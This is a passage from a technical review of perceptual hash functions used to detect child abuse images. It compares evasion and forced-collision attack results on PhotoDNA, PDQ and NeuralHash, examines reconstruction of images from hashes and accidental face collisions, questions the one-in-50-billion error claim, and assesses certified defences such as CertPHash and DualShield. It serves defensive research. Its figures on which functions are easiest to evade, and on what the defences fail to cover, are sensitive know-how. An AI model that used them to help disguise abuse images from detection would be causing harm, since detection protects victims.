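Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and reported "notable robustness" against black-box attacks. In their view, earlier researchers had ignored the limits real attackers face.

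They therefore allowed at most 5,000 hash computations per image and limited the visible change to an average of less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Within these limits, they forced no collisions on 100 photographs. Their best evasion attack succeeded with 1% of the photographs against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. These results support the claim of robustness for PDQ and for forced collisions, but contradict it for evasion of PhotoDNA.

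For the other cases, Madden and colleagues compared their limits with those of the earlier studies:

| Attack | Study | Hash computations per image | Average change per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading PDQ | Jain and colleagues | up to 8 million | up to 0.10 | 73% |
| Evading PDQ | Madden and colleagues | up to 5,000 | below 0.10 | at most 1% |
| Forced match, PDQ | Prokos and colleagues | about 600,000 | 0.42 | 100% |
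| Forced match, PDQ | Madden and colleagues | up to 5,000 | below 0.10 | 0% |
| Forced match, PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | about 2 million | 0.19 | 83% |
| Forced match, PhotoDNA | Madden and colleagues | up to 5,000 | below 0.10 | 0% |

The limit on visible change explains only a small part of the disagreement about evading PDQ. Jain and colleagues succeeded with every image when there was no limit, and still succeeded with 73% at a limit of 0.10, even at their loosest threshold. The rest of the gap, from 73% to 1%, must have another cause, most likely the number of computations. Jain and colleagues allowed up to eight million, though most of their images needed only a few per cent of that. Even a few hundred thousand computations is dozens of times more than Madden and colleagues allowed.

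Visible change matters much more for forced matches. The average changes that Prokos and colleagues made were about two and four times larger than Madden and colleagues' limit, so many of their successes would have counted as failures however long the attack ran. Madden and colleagues also allowed a forced match on PDQ to differ from the target in at most 25 bits, compared with 90 in the earlier study. That threshold is closer to what a platform could use in practice, so their result is a useful correction to the 100% success rate against PDQ.

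Their figure for evading PhotoDNA also needs some caution. They counted differing bits, although PhotoDNA's output is a list of numbers. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing a number by one can flip all eight of its bits. Some images they counted as disguised might still have matched if they had compared the numbers themselves.

Attackers need not stop at 5,000 computations, because anyone can run PDQ on their own computer, and people with the leaked software can do the same with PhotoDNA. The limit might be realistic if attackers had to send every attempt to a company that could notice and block them. Madden and colleagues also used local copies, and say the software's slowness limited how many images and computations they could process. An attacker who can wait a few hours does not face that limit, and Deryck and colleagues' attacks take only minutes.

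As a defence, Madden and colleagues also propose flipping some of the hash's bits at random so that attackers get less reliable information. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the best attack on PhotoDNA succeeded with 27% of the images instead of 92%. But the flipping also makes true copies look less alike. McKeown and Buchanan found that strongly recompressed photographs differ from their originals in about 1% of PDQ's bits, and flipping a tenth of the bits would raise that to about 11%. An operator would have to loosen the threshold to keep finding such copies.

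### How much did secrecy protect?

Comparing PhotoDNA with PDQ is a rough natural experiment on secrecy, because Microsoft kept its hash function secret while Meta published its own in full. Secrecy delayed outside study of PhotoDNA. Eleven years passed before somebody extracted a working copy, and nearly six more before researchers published the mathematics.

The working copy seems to have been the more important loss. Prokos and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate each function, then altered images to fool the imitation instead of the real one. None of the 30 images fooled PhotoDNA or PDQ. A better imitation might work, but on this evidence attackers gain a great deal from running the function itself. Once researchers could run PhotoDNA, they cut the time needed to force a match from four hours to half an hour, partly by using what was already public about its design. A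 full mathematical description then cut it to minutes or seconds.

According to Jain and colleagues, earlier work by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer concluded that perceptual hash functions should stay secret for this reason. Prokos and colleagues favour openness, as Abelson and colleagues do, but they did not publish their attack code, and they told both companies about their results.

Secrecy also kept independent researchers from checking PhotoDNA's accuracy, including the often repeated claim of at most one false match in 50 billion. A published design is not necessarily easier to attack than a secret one. PDQ has been open to study since 2019, yet it held up better than PhotoDNA against forced matches in Prokos and colleagues' tests.

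Microsoft cannot recall the leaked copy. It could replace PhotoDNA with a new function, but the old hashes would not work with it. The organisations that legally hold the original images would have to rehash them, and every platform would have to switch to the new function.

Operators can still protect the reference lists, which attackers need to force matches. A full list would also let offenders check which of their images are on it. Some proposals for client-side scanning would put the list on every phone, where skilled users might extract it.

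### What a hash reveals about its image

Reference lists would also be sensitive if people could turn hashes back into pictures. Microsoft has said this is impossible with PhotoDNA. *Privacy verification of PhotoDNA based on machine learning* (Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai, 2019), a study done with the company, found that PhotoDNA hashes resisted attempts to classify the images behind them. Athalye challenged Microsoft's claim in 2021 by partly reconstructing images from PhotoDNA hashes, and Deryck and colleagues have since recovered rough shapes. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity photographs, using a graphics card from 2015. From hashes alone, it produced faces that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and aHash, and judged the PhotoDNA results the best.

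It is less clear how much of this came from the hashes. A generator trained only on faces will produce a plausible face from almost any input. Hawkes and colleagues ran PDQ on the faces they had rebuilt from PDQ hashes, and on average 54.8% of the bits matched the original hashes. Unrelated photographs also agree on about half of their bits, though Hawkes and colleagues treat 50% agreement as recovering half of the image's features. For PhotoDNA the figure was 61%, and a cruder comparison gave 87%. Madden and colleagues had some success reconstructing faces and handwritten digits from PhotoDNA hashes, but they could not recognise the people, and their reconstructions failed on more varied photographs.

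A PhotoDNA hash therefore reveals something about its image, while the evidence that a PDQ hash does so is weaker. This gives organisations that share reference lists a reason to guard the hashes almost as carefully as the images, as Hawkes and colleagues recommend. They suggest cryptographic matching that would show a platform only the hashes of images it already stores. They also object to Take It Down's assurance to users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash, and say that the American centre did not answer their two letters about this in 2023. They advise users to think carefully before reporting an image that may never appear online. But the service can block an image only if somebody has reported it, and reporting early may stop a blackmailer from posting it.

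## Accidental matches between unrelated photographs

Deryck and colleagues needed a few minutes of computing to force a match on PhotoDNA, but unrelated photographs can also match by accident, and the person affected may have done nothing more than upload a portrait. In work for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, measured how often accidental matches happen, without altering any image to force one.

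They hashed CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, with both NeuralHash and the leaked PhotoDNA software. For NeuralHash, they also made four blurred versions, three with light, medium or heavy blur over the whole picture and one with only the face blurred. For comparison, they hashed an equally large set of photographs without people. They chose faces because both abuse images and the photographs on people's phones often contain them. They added blur because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide the perpetrators' identities.

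The researchers looked at each pair of matching photographs and decided whether they were copies or a false match. They counted doubtful cases as copies, so their counts of false matches may be slightly low.

### How soon an ideal code would repeat

In a group of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, because the chance of a match depends on the number of pairs, which is 253. We can use the same reasoning to estimate how many images a hash function can process before two of them share a code by chance.

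A set of *N* images contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If each of the 96 bits in a NeuralHash code were like the toss of a fair coin, independent of the others, any given pair would match with probability 1/2⁹⁶. The expected number of matching pairs would then be about

*N*² / 2⁹⁷

For an ideal 96-bit code, the expected number of colliding pairs reaches one half when the number of images, *N*, is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound, which is roughly how many images one would have to hash before expecting the first collision. The exponent is half the code's length in bits because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. With only 202,599 images, the chance of any collision would be less than one in a billion billion.

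### Why faces collide sooner

Real codes fall short of this ideal in two ways. Some bits are biased, meaning that they come out as 1 much more or much less than half the time. If a bit equals 1 with probability *p*, two unrelated images agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A fair bit gives 0.5, while a bit that equals 1 for 80% of images gives 0.68. For a whole code with independent bits, one multiplies these probabilities together:

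P(match) = Π (*pᵢ*² + (1 − *pᵢ*)²)

If each of the 96 bits had the same value in 80% of images, the chance of two unrelated photographs having identical codes would be about 1/2⁵³, the same as for an ideal 53-bit code.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the bias of each bit on 30,000 images from each set. For photographs without people, every bit equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces 61 did. The range is wide, since a fair bit measured on 30,000 images should stay within about one percentage point of 50%. The choice of range does not affect their collision estimates, which use the measured frequencies. If bias were the only problem, the first collision should come after about 2⁴³·⁵ (12 trillion) images for unblurred faces and about 2³⁴·¹ (18 billion) for heavily blurred faces.

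Bits can also be correlated, so that knowing one helps to predict another. Two bits that always agree carry no more information than one. The researchers checked how often each pair of bits agreed, and expected a rate between 40% and 60%. The rate fell outside that range for 0.2% of pairs in photographs without people, 14% in unblurred faces and 48% in heavily blurred faces.

This check does not separate correlation from bias, because two independent bits that each equal 1 for 80% of images would agree 68% of the time. The early collisions are better evidence of correlation. The first collision between unblurred faces appeared after about 2¹⁶ (roughly 70,000) images, but with bias alone it would have been expected after 12 trillion.

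NeuralHash sets each bit of a hash according to which side of a plane the image's embedding falls on. Portraits look alike, so their embeddings probably point in a similar direction, and most of them fall on the same side of many planes. This may be why faces cause accidental matches. PhotoDNA doesn't use such planes, but its hash values are also uneven. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Martin Steinebach reports that the 144 numbers in its hashes averaged about 64 across 160,000 varied photographs. If the function used all values from 0 to 255 equally, the average would be 127.5.

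### The collisions they found

The full results cover 202,599 images in each row.

| Function and images | Images hashed before the first false match | False matches | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no people | none found | 0 | – |
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 70,000 | 12 | 65% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 38,000 | 12 | 66% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 70,000 | 6 | 77% |
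| NeuralHash, medium blur | 6,200 | 126 | 58% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 3,100 | 270 | 47% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, threshold 150 | 131,000 | 1 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, threshold 175 | 25,000 | 32 | 18% |

PhotoDNA also produced no false matches on photographs without people. With heavy blur, two NeuralHash codes each matched five different photographs. The newer version of NeuralHash, found on Mac computers, again produced 12 false matches on unblurred faces but did much worse than the older version on blurred ones. When only the face was blurred, it produced 90 false matches, compared with 6.

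To compare the functions, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated an effective hash length, the length of an ideal code that would produce as many false matches as they had observed. An ideal *n*-bit code gives one false match in 2ⁿ comparisons, so a function that gives one in *M* has an effective length of log₂ *M*. NeuralHash's 96-bit codes have an effective length of 30.7 bits on unblurred faces and 26 on heavily blurred ones. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit codes have an effective length of 34.2 bits at the stricter threshold and 29.2 at the looser one. Part of PhotoDNA's loss is deliberate, because it accepts codes that are merely close, and each listed code therefore matches many others.

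The two researchers say their work is the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. But Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, had already found two in August 2021, the day after the first forced collision became public. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) describes a search of 1.43 million photographs in ImageNet. One pair showed a nail and a ski, and the other showed a hatchet and a worm. They were among 595 matches between files that were not identical. Nearly all the other matches were resized, recompressed or otherwise edited copies, which NeuralHash is meant to match.

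In Dwyer's search of ordinary photographs, NeuralHash made one false match in about 500 billion comparisons. The search covered about a trillion distinct pairs (the post's figure of two trillion counts each pair twice). The rate for unblurred faces was about 300 times higher, at one in about 1.6 billion. At Dwyer's rate, a set of 202,599 photographs would be expected to contain only 0.04 false matches, so finding none among photographs without people is unsurprising and does not mean that such photographs never collide.

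McKeown and Buchanan also found little wrong with NeuralHash on varied photographs. Among a million Flickr images, no more than five shared any one code, and the distances between unrelated images followed the expected bell curve fairly well. A function can therefore appear reliable on a broad mixture of images but do much worse on one common kind.

### One in 50 billion images or comparisons?

PhotoDNA's supporters have said for years that it makes no more than one false match in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated the figure in 2023, saying it was "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (Farid, 2019), written testimony to the US Congress by PhotoDNA's co-developer. The testimony gives an "expected error rate" of about one in 50 billion, but does not explain where that number comes from or what it counts.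 It could mean one in 50 billion comparisons between two codes, or one in 50 billion images that a platform checks against its whole list.

The new measurements can test both readings. After setting aside the copies, the researchers had 197,970 distinct photographs, which form

197,970 × 197,969 / 2 ≈ 19.6 billion pairs

At a threshold of 150, one of those pairs was a false match. That is about one in 20 billion comparisons, close to the advertised one in 50 billion. The true rate is also very uncertain with only one false match. A function with exactly the advertised rate would still produce at least one false match in about a third of tests this large. The result at this threshold is therefore consistent with the claim, if the claim refers to comparisons. At 175, there were 32 false matches, or one in about 600 million comparisons. That is roughly 80 times the advertised rate, which is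 too large a difference to be due to chance.

A platform, though, compares each upload with every code on its reference list, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false match. If one comparison in *M* goes wrong and the list holds *L* codes, the probability that an image falsely matches at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/*M*)^*L* ≈ *L* / *M*

The approximation holds as long as *L*, the size of the list, is much smaller than *M*. At the stricter threshold, *M* is 2³⁴·², or about 19.7 billion, so the rate per image is roughly *L* / 2³⁴·².

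| Codes on the list | Face photographs with a false match |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 300,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 200 (0.5%) |

The size of the list used when PhotoDNA was being tested helps explain the first row. Farid said in an interview with Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that it held 12 codes. With a list that short, the rate per image is only 12 times the rate per comparison, so it would have been easy to treat the two as roughly the same. The second row is an image count that Steinebach attributes to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles such lists. The foundation has also given a figure of 29 million hashes, which includes cryptographic hashes and codes for videos as well as perceptual hashes. At the looser threshold, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that 16% of face photographs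 would match something among 100 million codes.

Farid told Congress that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. If the error rate is one in 50 billion images, Facebook would get one false match every 50 days. If it is one in 50 billion comparisons, and the list holds a million codes, Facebook would get 20,000 a day. The rate measured on faces would give about 50,000 a day if every upload were a portrait like those in the test.

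The original requirement supports reading the error rate as per image rather than per comparison. In 2008, Microsoft, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Farid set requirements for any detection technology. According to the text that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote, it must "misclassify an image" as child pornography at a rate of no more than one in 50 billion. A platform misclassifies an image if the image falsely matches any code on the list, so the wording is hard to read as a rate per comparison. The 2019 testimony also fits this reading, since Farid contrasted PhotoDNA's error rate with that of an AI system that misjudged about one image in ten, and discussed both in terms of daily uploads.

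Farid's explanation two years later better fits the other reading, in which the figure applies to comparing a pair of images. In the interview with Fairbrother, he called PhotoDNA's codes "distinct" to about one in 50 billion and spoke of making sure not to "misidentify two images". He also agreed with the interviewer that the requirements, including the limit of one error in 50 billion, had been "set up to fail", because no technology could meet them when they were proposed. He had responded by changing the task from recognising any abuse image to finding copies of known ones.

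The number appears first as a target and later as the performance of the finished product. Somebody may have measured PhotoDNA and found that it met the target, but no published test shows this, and other advertised figures span a factor of a thousand. The Washington Times (2010) quoted Farid as giving a false-positive rate of "less than one in 1 billion". ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, put it at one in 10 billion. Steinebach cites a claim of less than one in a trillion, attributed to the American centre, and suspects that it mixes testing with mathematical assumptions.

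If the claimed rate of one in 50 billion is a rate per image, it is far too low for face photographs. With a list of a million codes, the measured rate is about 2.5 million times higher. Even with a single code on the list, the rate would be slightly higher than claimed, although one observed false match is too little evidence to confirm so small a difference. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel overstate their results when they write that they observed false-positive rates from 10⁻³ to more than 10⁻¹. At the stricter PhotoDNA threshold, two of their photographs were involved in a false match, or about one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The highest rates in their paper are projections to collections of up to 100 million images.

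### How far the projections can be trusted

Extrapolating from 200,000 images to 100 million assumes that the extra images resemble the first ones and that false matches are spread evenly among them. The researchers checked their formula against the collisions they had counted, and it fitted well. For NeuralHash sets with too few collisions to check, they repeated the comparison using only 56 of the 96 bits, which made collisions more common. They could not check the formula for PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 because they had only one false match.

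The assumption that false matches are spread evenly across images is the weaker one. Some kinds of picture may match many others while most match none, as the groups of three, four and five blurred photographs with the same code suggest. In that case, the total number of false matches would still grow as predicted but involve fewer images, so the estimate of 0.5% would be closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

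More seriously, the test compared celebrity portraits with other celebrity portraits, whereas a platform compares all sorts of uploads with a list of abuse images. Many of those images contain faces, but also bodies, rooms and furniture, and few are likely to be posed like a publicity photograph. The false match rate depends on how much the uploads resemble the listed images, so the real rate could be far lower than in the test. It could also be higher for some uploads, such as family pictures composed like listed images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that CelebA is narrow. It consists mostly of frontal views, and more than 70% of its photographs show white people. They asked organisations with access to abuse images to help with a proper test, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper.

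Microsoft's threshold and distance measure are also unknown. The single false match at the stricter setting had a distance of 144, so a threshold of 140 would have avoided it but missed more copies. The researchers also tried the threshold used by Prokos and colleagues, and report results less favourable to PhotoDNA.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) counted only identical NeuralHash codes as matches. Allowing near matches would lower the miss rates and raise the number of false matches. Their rates are also per image, whereas Apple would have acted on an account only after 30 matches. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that false positives would make a large deployment of NeuralHash "unworkable". In the final version, they acknowledge that safeguards such as the 30-match threshold could reduce the problem substantially.

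The miss rates of 24% and 18% need the most caution. The 4,629 photographs that should have matched include identical pictures and pictures with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs of the same person in a very similar pose, which are not copies even if they were taken a second apart. The paper does not report how many of each there were. If most of the missed pairs were separate photographs, the rates are a poor measure of how often the function overlooks a real copy. The false-match rate also looks better than it otherwise would, because a match between two different photographs did not count as an error if the poses were close enough.

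### The earlier study of PhotoDNA

Steinebach had evaluated the same function much more favourably. With a threshold between 150 and 175, he found no false matches and detected about 99% of recompressed or resized copies, so he recommended that range. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their two thresholds from this recommendation and say their results contradict it.

The two studies agree more closely on false matches than they appear to, because Steinebach's test was too small to find any at the rates that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later measured. Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders with one another, and then 600 photographs with a collection of 160,000. He made about 98 million comparisons, 1/200 of the number in the later study. At the later study's rates, he should have expected 0.16 false matches at a threshold of 175 and 0.005 at 150. He called his experiments minimal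 compared with practical use, and warned that a service checking billions of images a day might need a lower threshold.

The studies differ on missed copies mainly because they tested different things. Steinebach made his copies by re-saving photographs at a lower quality or another size. PhotoDNA missed a little over 1% of these at a threshold of 150, and about 0.5% at 175. His figures are the better guide to ordinary copies, while the later ones show how PhotoDNA performs when similarity is defined more loosely. He also noticed that the hashes of different photographs from the same series could be close together. The nearest such pair in his larger test had a distance of 221 and seemed to come from one burst. He suggested that PhotoDNA could be seen as also recognising similar content, which some forensic investigators find useful, though it is a source of false matches for a platform that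 reports its users.

### What Apple and Microsoft replied

Apple confirmed the NeuralHash results and the researchers discussed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, so there is little doubt that the collisions are real and not an artefact of leaked or outdated software. Neither company's response establishes how often collisions would happen with real uploads and a real list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider their estimates consistent with the 0.12% error rate after appeals that Meta reported for 2024, but that rate depends on human checks as well as matching.

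Those checks vary between companies. Farid told Fairbrother in the interview that some companies using PhotoDNA reviewed matches themselves, while others trusted the stated error rate and sent reports straight to the American centre. He regarded this as safe because somebody at the centre would look at the image before the police contacted anyone. But nobody has publicly verified the error rate those companies relied on, one in 50 billion images. Organisations that hold both the abuse images and the codes could test it by checking a large collection of ordinary photographs against their lists and publishing the threshold, the length of the list and the number of false matches.

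## CertPHash and DualShield, two defences against evasion

Reviewers never see a disguised copy that the hash function has missed, so a defence against evasion has to be part of the matching. Unlike NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ, both CertPHash and DualShield offer a mathematical proof that sufficiently small changes to an image cannot prevent a match. CertPHash is a new hash function, while DualShield is an addition to existing ones. However, the proofs cover only small changes, and the more effective half of DualShield cannot help with abuse images already in circulation.

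### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Developers often strengthen a neural network through adversarial training, in which they attack it during training and teach it to give the right answer on the altered images. They then test it with more attacks, but these tests show only whether those particular attacks work. A certificate is a proof that covers every change below a stated size, called the certified radius, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

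Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025), in *DINOHash*, used adversarial training to build a perceptual hash that they described as resistant to attack. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, attacked it with full knowledge of the network and evaded a match with every image they tried. They allowed fairly large changes to the images, and at the smallest changes they tested, attackers without knowledge of the network succeeded only 4% of the time, so the training may well have helped. But without a proof, nobody could say in advance which attacks the hash would withstand.

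A hash can also resist attacks well without a certificate. Slides for *RD-PHash*, another proposed defence, report that it outperformed CertPHash in attack tests, although its designers have not yet produced a proof.

### How CertPHash works

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to reproduce the outputs of existing hash functions. One network learned to compute PhotoDNA's 144 numbers from photographs, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, as PDQ does. A smaller network learned to compute PDQ's 256 bits from images of handwritten digits.

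The proof tracks a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Yang and colleagues give a small example with three layers, which multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4 in turn. After each of the first two layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input can be anything from −1 to 2, the first layer gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second layer then gives 0 to 12, and the third gives 0 to 48. Every input from −1 to 2 must therefore produce an output from 0 to 48, so there is no need to test the inputs individually.

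For a photograph, the starting range contains every version in which each colour value has changed by no more than a set amount. If every hash in the final range is within the matching threshold of the original's hash, none of those versions can evade a match.

In an ordinary network, the ranges widen so much from layer to layer that the last one is almost useless. CertPHash therefore trains the network to keep them narrow, by minimising

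*L* = *L*(evasion) + λ*L*(collision) + μ*L*(functionality)

The evasion term is an upper limit on how far an altered image's hash can be from the hash the network should give. The collision term penalises the network if the hashes of altered versions of two different images could come within the threshold of each other. This term is essential because a network that gave every image the same hash would be impossible to evade but would match everything. The functionality term keeps the ranges stable early in training, while the permitted change gradually grows. The term is then removed. λ and μ weight the collision and functionality terms.

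### What CertPHash guarantees, and at what cost

Yang and colleagues proved for all 10,000 photographs they checked, which showed people and everyday scenes, that no change of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value could evade a match. For an ordinary network that had learned the same hashes, they could not prove this for any photograph, even when they limited changes to 4 levels. For a network with adversarial training, they could prove it for 0.01% of the photographs at 8 levels.

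The researchers also attacked all three networks, because failing to find a proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. They allowed changes slightly larger than the certificate covers. They evaded the ordinary network with 89% of the photographs, the adversarially trained one with 69%, and CertPHash with 1%.

The network's guarantee would be weaker with a stricter matching threshold. For the PhotoDNA hashes, Yang and colleagues used a generous threshold of 1,800, which Prokos and colleagues had chosen by comparing only 157 photographs.

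The proof against forced collisions is much more limited. It has to work backwards from a hash to all the images that could produce it, which takes too much computing for the photograph network. Yang and colleagues therefore tried it only on handwritten digits, where they certified about 95% of the images, and only for changes of up to 96 levels. For photographs they ran only attack tests, which forced a collision 19% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary network.

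In the CertPHash paper's own tests, the guarantees barely reduced accuracy. Each function was scored on how well it separated edited copies from unrelated images, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Across 16 kinds of ordinary edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84. That version of CertPHash was trained to resist changes of only one level. In a separate test on celebrity portraits and explicit images, training for eight levels instead of one lowered the score only from 0.914 to 0.911.

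However, this kind of score is a poor guide for a platform. A score of 0.98 means that a random unrelated pair looks closer than a random true copy about 2% of the time, but a platform that makes a trillion comparisons a day needs to know about much rarer errors. When Sun and colleagues tested the PhotoDNA-based version of CertPHash, it matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, a typical upload would match about 59,000 codes on a list of a million. Sun and colleagues used a different threshold from Yang and colleagues, and a better threshold might lower the error rate, but no platform could use a function with a rate close to this.

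Training CertPHash took about six hours on one data-centre graphics card, compared with a little over an hour for the ordinary network. Once trained, it takes no longer than the ordinary network to compute a hash. Adopting CertPHash would be harder than training it because, like any other replacement for PhotoDNA, it would need new reference lists.

### DualShield's majority vote

DualShield leaves the hash function unchanged. Instead of comparing an upload with a reference image once, the operator adds random noise to both images, hashes them and compares the hashes. The operator repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise and accepts the majority decision. This technique is called randomised smoothing. (Madden and colleagues also used randomness as a defence, but they flipped bits in the finished hash.)

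In Sun and colleagues' version, the first 100 comparisons decide whether the images match. Another 5,000 comparisons estimate *p*, the probability that a noisy comparison gives the same answer. Since these are only a sample, the operator uses a cautious lower estimate of *p*, chosen so that the true value is at least that high with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Sun and colleagues measure colour values from 0 to 1 and set σ to 0.10, or about 25 levels out of 255. The radius is zero if half of the noisy comparisons match, 0.1 if 84% match, 0.2 if 97.7% match, and 0.3 if 99.86% match.

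To see why this works, picture an image surrounded by a cloud of its noisy versions. If an attacker moves the image a short distance compared with the width of the cloud, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the comparisons must still match. In the worst case, a change of size *s* lowers the probability of a match from *p* to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/σ)

This stays above one half as long as *s* is less than *R*. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change or how much the attacker knows.

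The second part of DualShield is called hardening. Before releasing an image, the publisher alters it so that its edited copies match it more reliably, while unrelated images still do not match. The publisher releases only the hardened version and uses it as the reference image, so anyone who wants to disguise a copy must start from an image that is unusually hard to disguise.

### Results for eight hash functions

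Sun and colleagues tested DualShield on eight neural hash functions, including NeuralHash, DINOHash and two versions of CertPHash. They used two public collections of photographs and one of AI-generated images. On average, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time without the defence and 11.8% with it. The success rate of black-box attacks fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. With smoothing alone, white-box attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time and black-box attacks 18.0%, so almost all the protection against black-box attacks came from hardening. The average certified radius was about 0.3.

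These averages include the PDQ-based version of CertPHash, which matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, with or without DualShield. Yang and colleagues had trained it on handwritten digits, which may be why it could not tell photographs apart. Nobody can evade a function that matches everything, so its perfect resistance is meaningless. When both CertPHash versions are excluded, DualShield reduced the average success rate from 100% to 15.8% for white-box attacks and from 27.5% to 1.7% for black-box attacks. That is still a large improvement, although Sun and colleagues leave stronger attacks designed around the defence to future work.

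DualShield reportedly caused few additional false matches, but the test covered only 2,000 unrelated pairs for each function. Finding no false matches in 2,000 pairs cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and a large platform needs a rate at least a million times lower than that.

Hardening also changes the published image more than the paper's description of it as "imperceptible" suggests. Images that Sun and colleagues hardened for NeuralHash had an average structural similarity of about 0.74 to the originals, well below the 0.965 of Struppek and colleagues' forced collisions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge visible changes in texture for some hash functions, and note that a publisher can use weaker hardening, which changes the image less but also protects it less.

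### What a radius of 0.3 covers

The certified radius is a straight-line distance between two images. To calculate the distance, one subtracts the images value by value, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The test images were 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 values in all. A distance of 0.3, spread evenly, changes each value by

0.3 / √786,432 ≈ 0.00034

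This is about 0.09 of one level out of 255. For a smaller image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be about 0.2 of a level.

Ordinary image files store whole levels, so they cannot record a change that small. The certificate covers changing about 5,800 of the values, or 0.7%, by one level each. It does not cover turning a single black pixel white, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Resaving a photograph as a JPEG usually changes it far more than the certificate allows.

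The true radius may be somewhat larger, because 0.3 is close to the most this test can certify. Seven of the eight functions have the same average radius, 0.2993, which is what the formula gives when all 5,000 noisy comparisons match. Making 20 times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.38.

The changes in Sun and colleagues' attacks were roughly 130 to 600 times larger than the certified radius, and the hardened images withstood most of the smaller changes. This resistance matters more in practice than the certificate, but the evidence for it, as for DINOHash, is that the attacks tried so far have mostly failed.

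CertPHash has a much wider guarantee, since it covers changes of up to eight levels in every colour value at once. But an attacker can exceed either limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks.

Neither certificate covers cropping or rotation. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, although people would hardly notice. DualShield also made some functions worse at recognising ordinary edited copies. When Sun and colleagues tested mild versions of seven common edits, including cropping and rotation, DualShield raised the share of copies missed from 0% to 7.7% for NeuralHash and from 0.5% to 23.6% for SSCD, a copy-detection model.

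Sun and colleagues also did not test forced collisions. The formula could in principle certify that an unrelated image will stay unmatched after a tiny change, but they report radii only for true copies. An operator would still need another safeguard against forced collisions, such as the second hash that Apple planned.

### Abuse images already in circulation

Hardening works only if the publisher applies it before anyone else gets the image. A photographer or news agency could do this, but people who share abuse images already have unhardened copies of them, and nobody can recall those. People who make new abuse images have no reason to harden them. Only smoothing can help with such images, and for NeuralHash it gives much weaker protection against white-box attacks:

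| Typical change to each colour value | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 levels out of 255 | 100% evaded | 44% | 0% |
| 26 levels | 100% | 76% | 2% |
| 52 levels | 100% | 94% | 60% |

Smoothing alone hardly helped NeuralHash against black-box attacks, reducing their average success rate from 35% to 32%. The largest changes in the table add heavy noise, which would deter somebody reposting a stolen photograph for its looks, but offenders may tolerate it as long as they can still recognise the content.

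Smoothing is also hard to fit into existing systems. It replaces each comparison with 5,100, and Sun and colleagues say future work should reduce this computation. It also adds noise to the reference image, so the operator needs the image itself, but platforms normally hold only hashes of abuse images. A child-protection organisation might be able to supply hashes of many noisy copies instead, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

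### Hashes with a cryptographic guarantee

Cryptographers have instead accepted that a short hash must sometimes give wrong answers, and tried to make the inputs that cause them too hard to find. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) introduced this approach, called robust property-preserving hashing. A separate procedure, Eval, uses only the hashes of two inputs to work out whether they have a given property, such as being close to each other.

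An ordinary similarity hash is likely to be right about any two inputs that somebody chose before picking the hash function at random. A robust one must also be right when the attacker sees the function first. Write *P*(*x*, *y*) for the true answer. An attacker who knows *h* and has realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of finding inputs for which

Eval(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≠ *P*(*x*, *y*)

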